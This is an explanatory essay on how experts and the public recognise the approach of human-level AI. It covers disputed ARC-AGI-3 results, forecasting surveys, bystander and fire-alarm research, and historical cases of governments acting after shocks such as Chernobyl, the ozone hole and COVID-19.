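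The foundation has interpreted these successes in two ways. It says that ARC-AGI-1 precisely identified when AI became able to reason about unfamiliar problems. It also believes that companies' models had, deliberately or not, trained on so many similar puzzles that they no longer needed to adapt much. One piece of evidence for this is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. Both could be partly right, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the scores.

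ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was supposed to be much harder to prepare for. It consists of simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. If a typical successful person needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score is about (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

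To set the human standard, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, though for many games six or more did. The best AI score at launch was 0.5 percent. The foundation called ARC-AGI-3 the only general test of its kind that AI had not saturated, and a few months later ARC Prize still described the games as easy for people but "hard for today's AI".

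In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's next major model, released at the start of September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and 100 percent.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that presents the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW admits that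 its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without saying that the harnesses differed.

Which score is fair depends on what the test is for. OpenAI had already argued, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that commercial developers tailor harnesses to each model, while ARC's was intentionally generic. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the test are off limits but general settings available to every customer are fine, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted harness seems to meet that condition, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a move ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Even in that harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about two months.

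The scoring rule might make this look more sudden than it was, but ARC Prize's observations suggest that the rule is not the main explanation. Runs stop at five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level just before the cutoff would score only about 4 percent, and could reach 100 percent by using fewer moves. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. But it found that once the leading models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. In the adapted harness, Astra beat the human standard on 96 percent of levels.

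ARC Prize called this a major milestone and a step change in capability, but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and began considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. This resembles the AI effect, although the foundation had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI had arrived. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each solved test leads to a new one about something else, and the series will show a gap until nobody can think of another test. Chollet has proposed that people will know AGI is here when they can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a reasonable definition, but as a warning it would come very late.

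### Does human-level AI already exist?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, predicted in 2025 that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records that he defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. The claim came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

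The best case for Brockman's view uses the ARC Prize Foundation's own definition, under which AGI can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than typical players. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and says the model helped solve long-standing open problems. No human is good at everything, so a few surprising weaknesses should not disqualify a machine from being AGI.

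The best case against it concerns the word "any". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, says ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation made the related argument that AI could automate work wherever the underlying model had enough knowledge of the subject and could check its answers exactly, as in programming, but that human reasoning doesn't have these limits. If so, a system could score above humans in mathematics and code and still be poor at jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is right.

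Much of this dispute is about definitions. Brockman and Walsh could agree on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. The claim in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* depends on an unusually weak definition, "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision and so leaves out most of what people mean by "general". HLMI has to be cheaper than people as well as better, and Astra was not cheaper even on ARC's games. The adapted run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC's human players cost about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

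Better definitions would not end the argument about AGI. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. One test of whether people disagree about facts rather than definitions is whether they would bet differently on something they could later observe, such as whether AI will complete a particular kind of project unaided by 2028.

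### The dates that experts gave

Yudkowsky tried to get such a bet at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored between 50 and 60 percent.

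The Winograd forecast seems to have held for its two years, but by the end of 2019 a model had passed 90 percent. Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to rule things out for decades should be able to list things they rule out for the next two years. The question also helps guard against the AI effect, because someone who has named a feat in advance can't so easily dismiss it as trivial afterwards.

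Large surveys ask for dates instead, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years.

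An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The RAND report describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked only whether such machines could be built. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. The group asked about occupations began by giving dates for four particular jobs, and then for one they expected to be automated especially late. After spreading those dates over the coming decades, they may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later still. Whatever the cause, a 77-year difference between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that most respondents did not have a worked-out forecast.

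Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Year asked | Respondents | Milestone | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | about 2060 |
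| 2016 | AI researchers | Every occupation automatable | about 2137 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every occupation automatable | 2164 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
| 2026 | AI experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
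| 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if this century |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for all occupations moved 48 years closer. Researchers clearly did treat recent progress as a sign. Yet the 77-year gap between the questions had only shrunk to 69, and Sarma and colleagues note that other changes in framing can move the HLMI date by another 10 to 15 years. Forecasting markets and models based on trends in computing power gave earlier dates, mostly in the 2030s.

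The 2026 panel's forecasts are harder to compare. Its milestone excludes physical work, which should make it easier to reach, but requires AI to beat very good professionals in every remaining occupation. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they don't reflect any doubts that it will. Even so, the dates are surprisingly late for people who had just seen several years of rapid progress, and much later than AI companies expect.

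### How good the forecasts were

Some forecasts can now be checked. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". Although the same experts gave such inconsistent dates for the end of human work, they had predicted fairly well when AI would manage tasks such as writing school essays.

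More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI agents to complete three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but agents reached that level in April.

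Todd's own mistakes are among the most informative, because he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had already reached 94 percent by September 2026. He attributes the miss to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might partly fade, and to misreading exponential growth in scores. Going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step on such a curve as going from 10 to 20, so AI can seem to have barely started on a test when it is only a few doublings from solving it.

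The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, which its AI agents had found. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given such progress a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to be much better at answering hard questions with known answers than at having new insights. A sceptic in 2025 would have given the same reason for thinking that high FrontierMath scores didn't mean much.

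However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasts were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They looked only a year ahead, which probably made them more accurate. Forecasts also vary with who makes them. Months after Epoch AI's forecasters predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, Todd predicted 32 percent for 2026.

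Forecasts about the wider world have erred less, or in the opposite direction. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. People who follow test scores have repeatedly seen AI improve faster than forecast, while people who follow the economy have seen little change, so the two groups could easily disagree even though both are paying attention.

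### The public and the insiders

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Swedish researchers Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey about AI, and 1,026 completed it between June and October 2024. Only 28.4 percent thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to put it more than 20 years away. Yet more people, 33.9 percent, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

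These answers may be more consistent than they sound. The first question covers every kind of job, including nursing and plumbing, and a person can reasonably believe that AI will outwit governments before it can do all of them. The survey also made people choose between "will" and "will not" rather than give a probability. Still, the answers suggest that a headline such as "few expect human-level AI" could badly misrepresent how worried people are about powerful AI.

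Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried about it. In surveys from the same year, Pew Research Center (2025) found American AI experts far more positive about AI than the public, although both groups feared that government oversight would be too lax. Swedes who said they knew a lot about AI were more likely to be optimists than sceptics, defined as people who doubted that AI would bring either great benefits or great harm.

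The clearest comparison of public and insider views is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), for which Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future. By 2030, 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of staff and 5 percent of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

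The question about work exaggerates the disagreement. Many of Anthropic's staff write code or do research on a computer, which AI is especially good at, whereas the public includes cooks and electricians. An engineer who says 80 percent and an electrician who says 10 may both be right. The question about Nobel-level discoveries is about the same thing for everyone, so there the groups do disagree about the future, although they may also have different ideas of what counts as Nobel-level. Anthropic's employees have seen more of the technology than most people, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, and they profit if others share that belief.

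Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was almost equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of how it affects jobs. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. If experience explains most of the gap in expectations, the public's should rise as the same tools spread to other workplaces. But Anthropic staff get new models first, so public expectations may still lag behind theirs.

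## Why might people see danger and still not act?

People may fail to act on a worrying sign even when all of them find it worrying. Each person may hide their concern, see that everyone else looks calm, and conclude that nothing is probably wrong. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky blamed it for much of the inaction on AI, drawing the idea from an experiment with smoke.

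### The smoke experiment

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters fed smoke through a small vent in the wall. They watched whether anyone would report it and ended the test six minutes after a student first noticed the smoke. By then it was hard to see through.

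Some students waited alone. Others waited in groups of three, none of whom knew about the smoke in advance. The rest each sat with two actors, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing.

| Who was in the room | Tests | Tests in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 (75 percent) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38 percent) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 1 (10 percent) |

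A group of three should be more likely than one person to report the smoke, because only one of them has to do it. If each member had independently reported it 75 percent of the time, the chance that nobody did would be 0.25³, or about 1.6 percent, so about 98 percent of groups would have reported it. For only 38 percent of groups to report it, each member acting independently would need to have about a one-in-seven chance of doing so.

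Eight groups is a small sample, so the true rate for groups could be well above or below 38 percent. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Even if students alone reported smoke only half the time, eight groups whose members decided independently would report it this rarely in only about one in 800 experiments.

The reason the groups did so badly is less clear. Students who had stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people. Latané and Darley thought the others' calm had changed how each student interpreted the smoke. Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment. In his account, people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and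 the others are doing the same.

Embarrassment doesn't easily explain the results of an experiment that the two psychologists published earlier that year. Participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who believed that four other people could also hear it were less likely to help, even though none of the others could see what they did. A second mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, fits this result better. Yudkowsky had described it in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, as everyone hoping that someone else will step forward first and take on the burden of acting.

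The explanations matter for AI because they call for different remedies. Someone misled by other people's calm needs better information, and someone afraid of embarrassment needs permission to act. Neither remedy will help much if everyone thinks the problem is somebody else's job.

### What later studies found

Later research supports the general finding, though the effect is smaller. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. That would lower a 50 percent chance of helping to roughly 36 percent. The effect was weaker in situations people perceived as dangerous. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing, so the 10 percent figure from the smoke experiment is a poor guide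 to ordinary groups.

People can be less likely to help when others are present, but obvious danger can remove nearly all of this effect. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Fischer and three colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone helped, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was large, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with company helped.

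Real street conflicts give an even more favourable picture. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 percent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and each extra bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10 percent. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most people did nothing, but there were enough bystanders that someone usually stepped in.

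These results don't overturn the smoke experiment, because it is much easier to recognise a fight than to tell smoke from steam. The early signs of human-level AI are more like the smoke, because people can dispute their meaning, as they did over ARC-AGI-3. Other people's calm probably influences us most when the evidence is unclear.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argues that people can fail to act on signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger. He points out that most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet he thinks people who would hesitate at the smoke leave readily when the alarm rings. If they had hesitated because a fire seemed unlikely, the alarm should make them hesitate even more. In his account, the alarm removes their fear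 by creating common knowledge, so nobody loses face by leaving.

Yudkowsky suspects that many people who find the arrival of human-level AI too uncertain to act on are mistaken about why they hesitate. To test this, he asks someone who gives it a 50 percent chance within a certain number of years, and who wants more evidence before acting, to imagine that everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on the proper response. If acting now feels much easier, he argues, their uncertainty wasn't really about the date. The test is suggestive, but it is hard to imagine the whole world agreeing about something without treating the agreement as evidence, so the test may not cleanly separate doubt about the date from reluctance to act without others.

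An alarm for AI would have to be a sign that people couldn't reasonably dispute, but they can always say, as with chess and Go, that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky read leading researchers' articles on why human-level AI was far off and worked out what would change their minds. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or be very impressed by how intelligent their systems seemed in conversation. But only the leading team is likely to see how to build it, and frontier work never stops being difficult. And he thought a system that impressive in conversation would already be human-level AI. He therefore argued against waiting for an alarm, predicting that there would be none except "an actual running AGI".

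That conclusion is alarming only if groups rarely escape danger without an alarm.

### Escaping without an alarm

Grace (2021), who also led the surveys of AI researchers, thought groups usually escape danger without an alarm, even in fires. She was agnostic about whether an alarm for human-level AI would ever come.

People often ignore real fire alarms. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once a warden in a vest gave them. These are little more than anecdotes, since the researchers never wrote up the rerun, but they are not isolated. *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (Proulx, 2000) links the problem to false alarms, among other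 causes.

A controlled experiment also suggests that people take cues from others even when an alarm is sounding. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested 150 people, one at a time, with a fire alarm in either a real room or a virtual copy of it. Compared with a control group, people were more likely to evacuate if a bystander did and less likely to if the bystander stayed.

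Alarms still save lives, and Grace thinks they do so in several ways. They wake people, make an unpleasant noise, and often have the authority of a school or an employer behind them. They also give a cautious person a reason to cite other than their own fear. This last effect is close to the one Yudkowsky had in mind, but it comes in degrees and doesn't require a single dramatic event. Some evidence about AI already has this effect to a small degree. Someone who feels awkward saying that AI seems frightening can instead cite the survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

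Grace thinks a group normally works out whether it is in danger by trading impressions. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. The group becomes more or less worried depending on what each person reports. Embarrassment slows this down, because people disguise their worries as jokes. Grace was once in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and quietly checked her phone for news.

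Someone who openly acts on a danger stakes their reputation on it being real. That gives others some evidence of the danger and makes it less embarrassing for the next person to act. Once enough people have acted, they may form a group with its own loyalties, in which being worried is a way to fit in. Grace cites the ozone hole and early experiments with recombinant DNA as cases in which concern spread from a few scientists without any single event convincing everyone.

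Grace also doubts that people in groups are hiding fear in particular. Wearing a cape in public feels hard in much the same way as reacting to smoke, though it doesn't make anyone look frightened. Perhaps walking out is awkward because the person leaving is implicitly asking the others to follow, and they might refuse. One could test this by having people say they are leaving because they are unreasonably cautious. That should make leaving harder for someone ashamed of fear, but easier for someone who only wants to avoid seeming to give orders. Grace suspects it would make leaving easier.

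Even so, Grace wrote that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and she suspected that people would agree to act on AI only when it was too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether concern can keep growing before human-level AI arrives.

### How one person can decide the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can greatly change how a group behaves. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose ten AI researchers are all privately worried, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks out alone, which prompts the second. Those two prompt the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

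If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but no one else does, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey of private opinion would show almost no difference between the two groups. Yet an outsider would see everyone in the original group raise the alarm, while the only person to do so in the changed group would look like an eccentric.

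Yudkowsky describes a group stuck like this, which only a signal reaching everyone at once can free. In Grace's account, thresholds keep changing as evidence accumulates, and one change can be enough to free the group. Suppose the most reluctant researcher sees something alarming, and their threshold drops from 9 to 1. There are now two speakers, so the two people with thresholds of 2 join them, and the alarm spreads to all ten.

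This can still be very slow. If each new speaker takes six months to prompt the next, the original ten need four and a half years to all speak up. An alarm that they all heard together could prompt them in one step. Alarms might matter because they shorten the recognition lag, even if a society can eventually recognise a danger without them. These figures are only an illustration, since real thresholds depend on who has spoken as well as how many, and ridicule can raise them again.

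### Public discussion since 2022

As Yudkowsky centrally predicted, no sign has so far convinced everyone that human-level AI is near, although AI now does many of the things people once proposed as signs. ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022, could hold the kind of sensible conversation that he had imagined sceptics would still be demanding shortly before the end. Many researchers were impressed, but few concluded that human-level AI had arrived, and sceptics turned to other things it couldn't do. Brockman's claim of AGI in 2026 didn't settle the matter either.

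He also expected prominent people to keep complaining that talk of catastrophe distracted from ordinary problems, such as biased loan decisions. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* made almost the same complaint, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears that AI would threaten humanity preposterous.

Yudkowsky was much less accurate about what people would dare to say. He thought the signs would have to be blatant before it was acceptable to suggest that human-level AI was even 10 years away, and that any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. Instead, public concern rose within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were real advances. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years off. Later that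 month hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Worry had become respectable while surveyed researchers, on average, still expected human-level AI to be decades away.

Yudkowsky allowed that people might start to speak up very near the end, and he could reply that 2023 may turn out to have been that point. Nobody can rule that out until human-level AI has clearly arrived. But he also expected people's understanding of how close it was to stay roughly as it was in 2017 until very near the end, and researchers' forecasts have moved a long way since 2017.

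Grace's account fits these events better. Concern grew in steps, respected people staked their reputations on it, and governments began to respond before experts agreed. Supporters and opponents of faster AI development also formed recognisable camps, much as she had described. It is harder to show that each speaker made the next one bolder, as in the threshold model, because they were all reacting to the same new systems at about the same time.

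Neither account explains why AI companies kept building AI after their leaders said publicly that it might cause human extinction. Those leaders weren't hiding their fear, and they knew without an alarm that others shared it. Cade and Miller offered a better explanation, that each competitor expects to lose if it holds back alone. Common knowledge of the danger wouldn't remove that incentive, although it might make an agreement easier to reach.

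### From a waiting room to a government

In the smoke experiment, a student only had to walk down a corridor and report the smoke, and one report was enough. By that standard, people passed the test on AI long ago, since Wiener had warned of the danger by 1960. But turning a warning into a law or an international agreement requires the consent of many people, and some of them, unlike the students, make money from what they would be restricting.

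Governments and companies also have advantages over a room of strangers. They can employ people to watch for danger who will look foolish if they miss it. They have years to talk, and their members know one another. In one experiment in *The Responsive Bystander* (2008), people in larger groups were less likely to intervene in street violence if the other bystanders were strangers, but more likely if they were friends. Colleagues at an AI company may behave more like friends, though friends can also share a reason to stay calm.

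However, having specialists can make other people less likely to act. According to *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, people were less willing to help if they had identified someone competent among the bystanders. Politicians may similarly leave AI to the experts, while experts at companies leave it to politicians. First aid is very different from AI policy, so this finding is a reason to look for the same problem there but only weak evidence that it exists.

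The experiments also don't show whether groups are too calm in general. As Grace points out, experimenters don't put people in real danger. The students who stayed in the room came to no harm, and anyone who reported a fire was mistaken. Three people who all doubt the evidence may have better reason to ignore it than one person who does. To find out whether groups underreact, someone would have to compare their reactions to many real threats, including some that came to nothing.

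One practical lesson Grace draws, to decide in advance when to act, may suit institutions better than individuals. A dean who makes students leave their dormitory whenever the alarm rings wrote that rule beforehand, away from the dormitory, and doesn't have to look frightened each time. Governments could likewise choose a measurable level of AI ability and decide in advance what must happen when a system reaches it. But nobody has the power to enforce such a rule on AI companies in several countries, as a dean can on students.

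## Do accidents and shocks make governments act?

Some people doubt that governments will act on test scores or expert opinion but expect them to act after a disaster. They argue that AI risk will seem abstract to most politicians and voters until an AI system does serious, visible harm. Such a warning shot could shorten both the recognition lag and the decision lag if it came early enough to leave time for the rest of the response.

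The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington, gave an influential account of when shocks change policy. People in power must recognise a problem at the same time as somebody has a workable solution ready and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office. Together these conditions open a "policy window", which usually closes soon. The people who use it, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have often promoted the same solution for years while waiting for a problem to attach it to.

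A disaster can make people recognise a problem and may change the politics, but it doesn't provide a solution. If Kingdon is right, a warning shot from AI would help most where somebody had already worked out what to do.

### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The operators' instruments showed the valve as closed, so they cut back the emergency water, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident did almost no physical harm to people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation of a chest X-ray. But roughly 140,000 people left the area, and American nuclear policy changed quickly.

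A presidential commission reported on the Three Mile Island accident in October 1979. Within nine months of the accident, the nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at its plants, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The NRC overhauled operator training, required plants to report significant events immediately, and expanded its inspections until at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

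Governments elsewhere studied the accident but signed no treaty. Sigvard Eklund, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), proposed one treaty on prompt notification of accidents and another on mutual help. The agency's board rejected both because it thought guidelines would be enough, and the IAEA issued those in 1984 and 1985, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*. Eklund's proposals lacked political support because the accident had hurt nobody abroad and several governments insisted that nuclear safety was a national responsibility.

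The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. According to IAEA records, Belgium complained at a special session that September that a radioactive cloud had reached it from 2,000 kilometres away, and that countries had no organised way to exchange information. Eklund's first treaty would have addressed this failure.

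Watanabe reports that experts from 62 countries drafted the two treaties within five weeks that summer, and that the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect a month later and the assistance treaty in February 1987. Governments could move so fast because the IAEA already had technical staff, lawyers and guidelines to work from, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Otherwise they might have spent months arguing over who should host the talks.

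Both treaties, however, dealt with what countries should do after an accident, and progress on preventing accidents was much slower. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, said the agency would consider mandatory safety standards, while the Soviet Union refused to consider compensating Western countries for their losses. Blix also planned to raise the number of voluntary plant inspections to 20 a year by 1988, but the agency carried out 11 in 1989 and only five to seven a year in the early 1990s. According to *New Convention on Nuclear Safety*, governments adopted the first major binding treaty on nuclear safety itself in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

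People who hope an accident would make governments act on AI, as Chernobyl did on nuclear power, usually have in mind the two treaties adopted within five months of it, on notifying other countries of an accident and on helping them respond. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the safety of the plants themselves, took eight years, and that delay may be more relevant to AI. A treaty modelled on the 1986 notification treaty would oblige a government to tell others that it had lost control of a dangerous AI system, but by then they might not be able to do much about it.

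### The hole in the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider controls. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98 percent of the substances that damage ozone.

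The treaty came 13 years after the hypothesis but little more than two years after the report of the hole. By then, other conditions also favored a treaty. The UN Environment Programme had run negotiations for years, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was good at brokering compromises. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had begun to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, wanted a strong treaty. The negotiators had designed a treaty that could start with modest cuts and become stricter.

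Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. The research flights that provided the strongest evidence against CFCs were still under way over Antarctica at the time. That is encouraging for AI, where causes will often be in dispute. It is less encouraging that DuPont could hope to profit from replacing CFCs, because AI companies have no safer product to sell that would do the same work.

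### Three warnings about pandemics

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 before health authorities contained it within about four months. In 2005 governments responded by strengthening the International Health Regulations, a binding set of rules on reporting outbreaks. Ebola struck West Africa in 2014. Many people criticised the World Health Organization (WHO) for declaring an international emergency late, and experts called the outbreak a wake-up call, but governments did not agree on a new treaty.

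COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country. Even so, WHO's members did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, and they adopted one only in May 2025. The treaty gives WHO no power to enforce it, the United States stayed out, and the negotiators postponed resolving a dispute over sharing pathogen samples. Scientists moved faster, developing vaccines within a year, although rich countries bought most of the early supply.

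COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, yet governments took about twelve times as long to adopt a treaty in response, even though WHO was already established and had nearly every country as a member. The proposed treaty would require countries to share things they wanted to keep. The United States and China were also quarrelling over where the virus had come from, whereas nobody could seriously dispute the source of the Chernobyl accident.

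### Five conditions, and how AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and an available solution.

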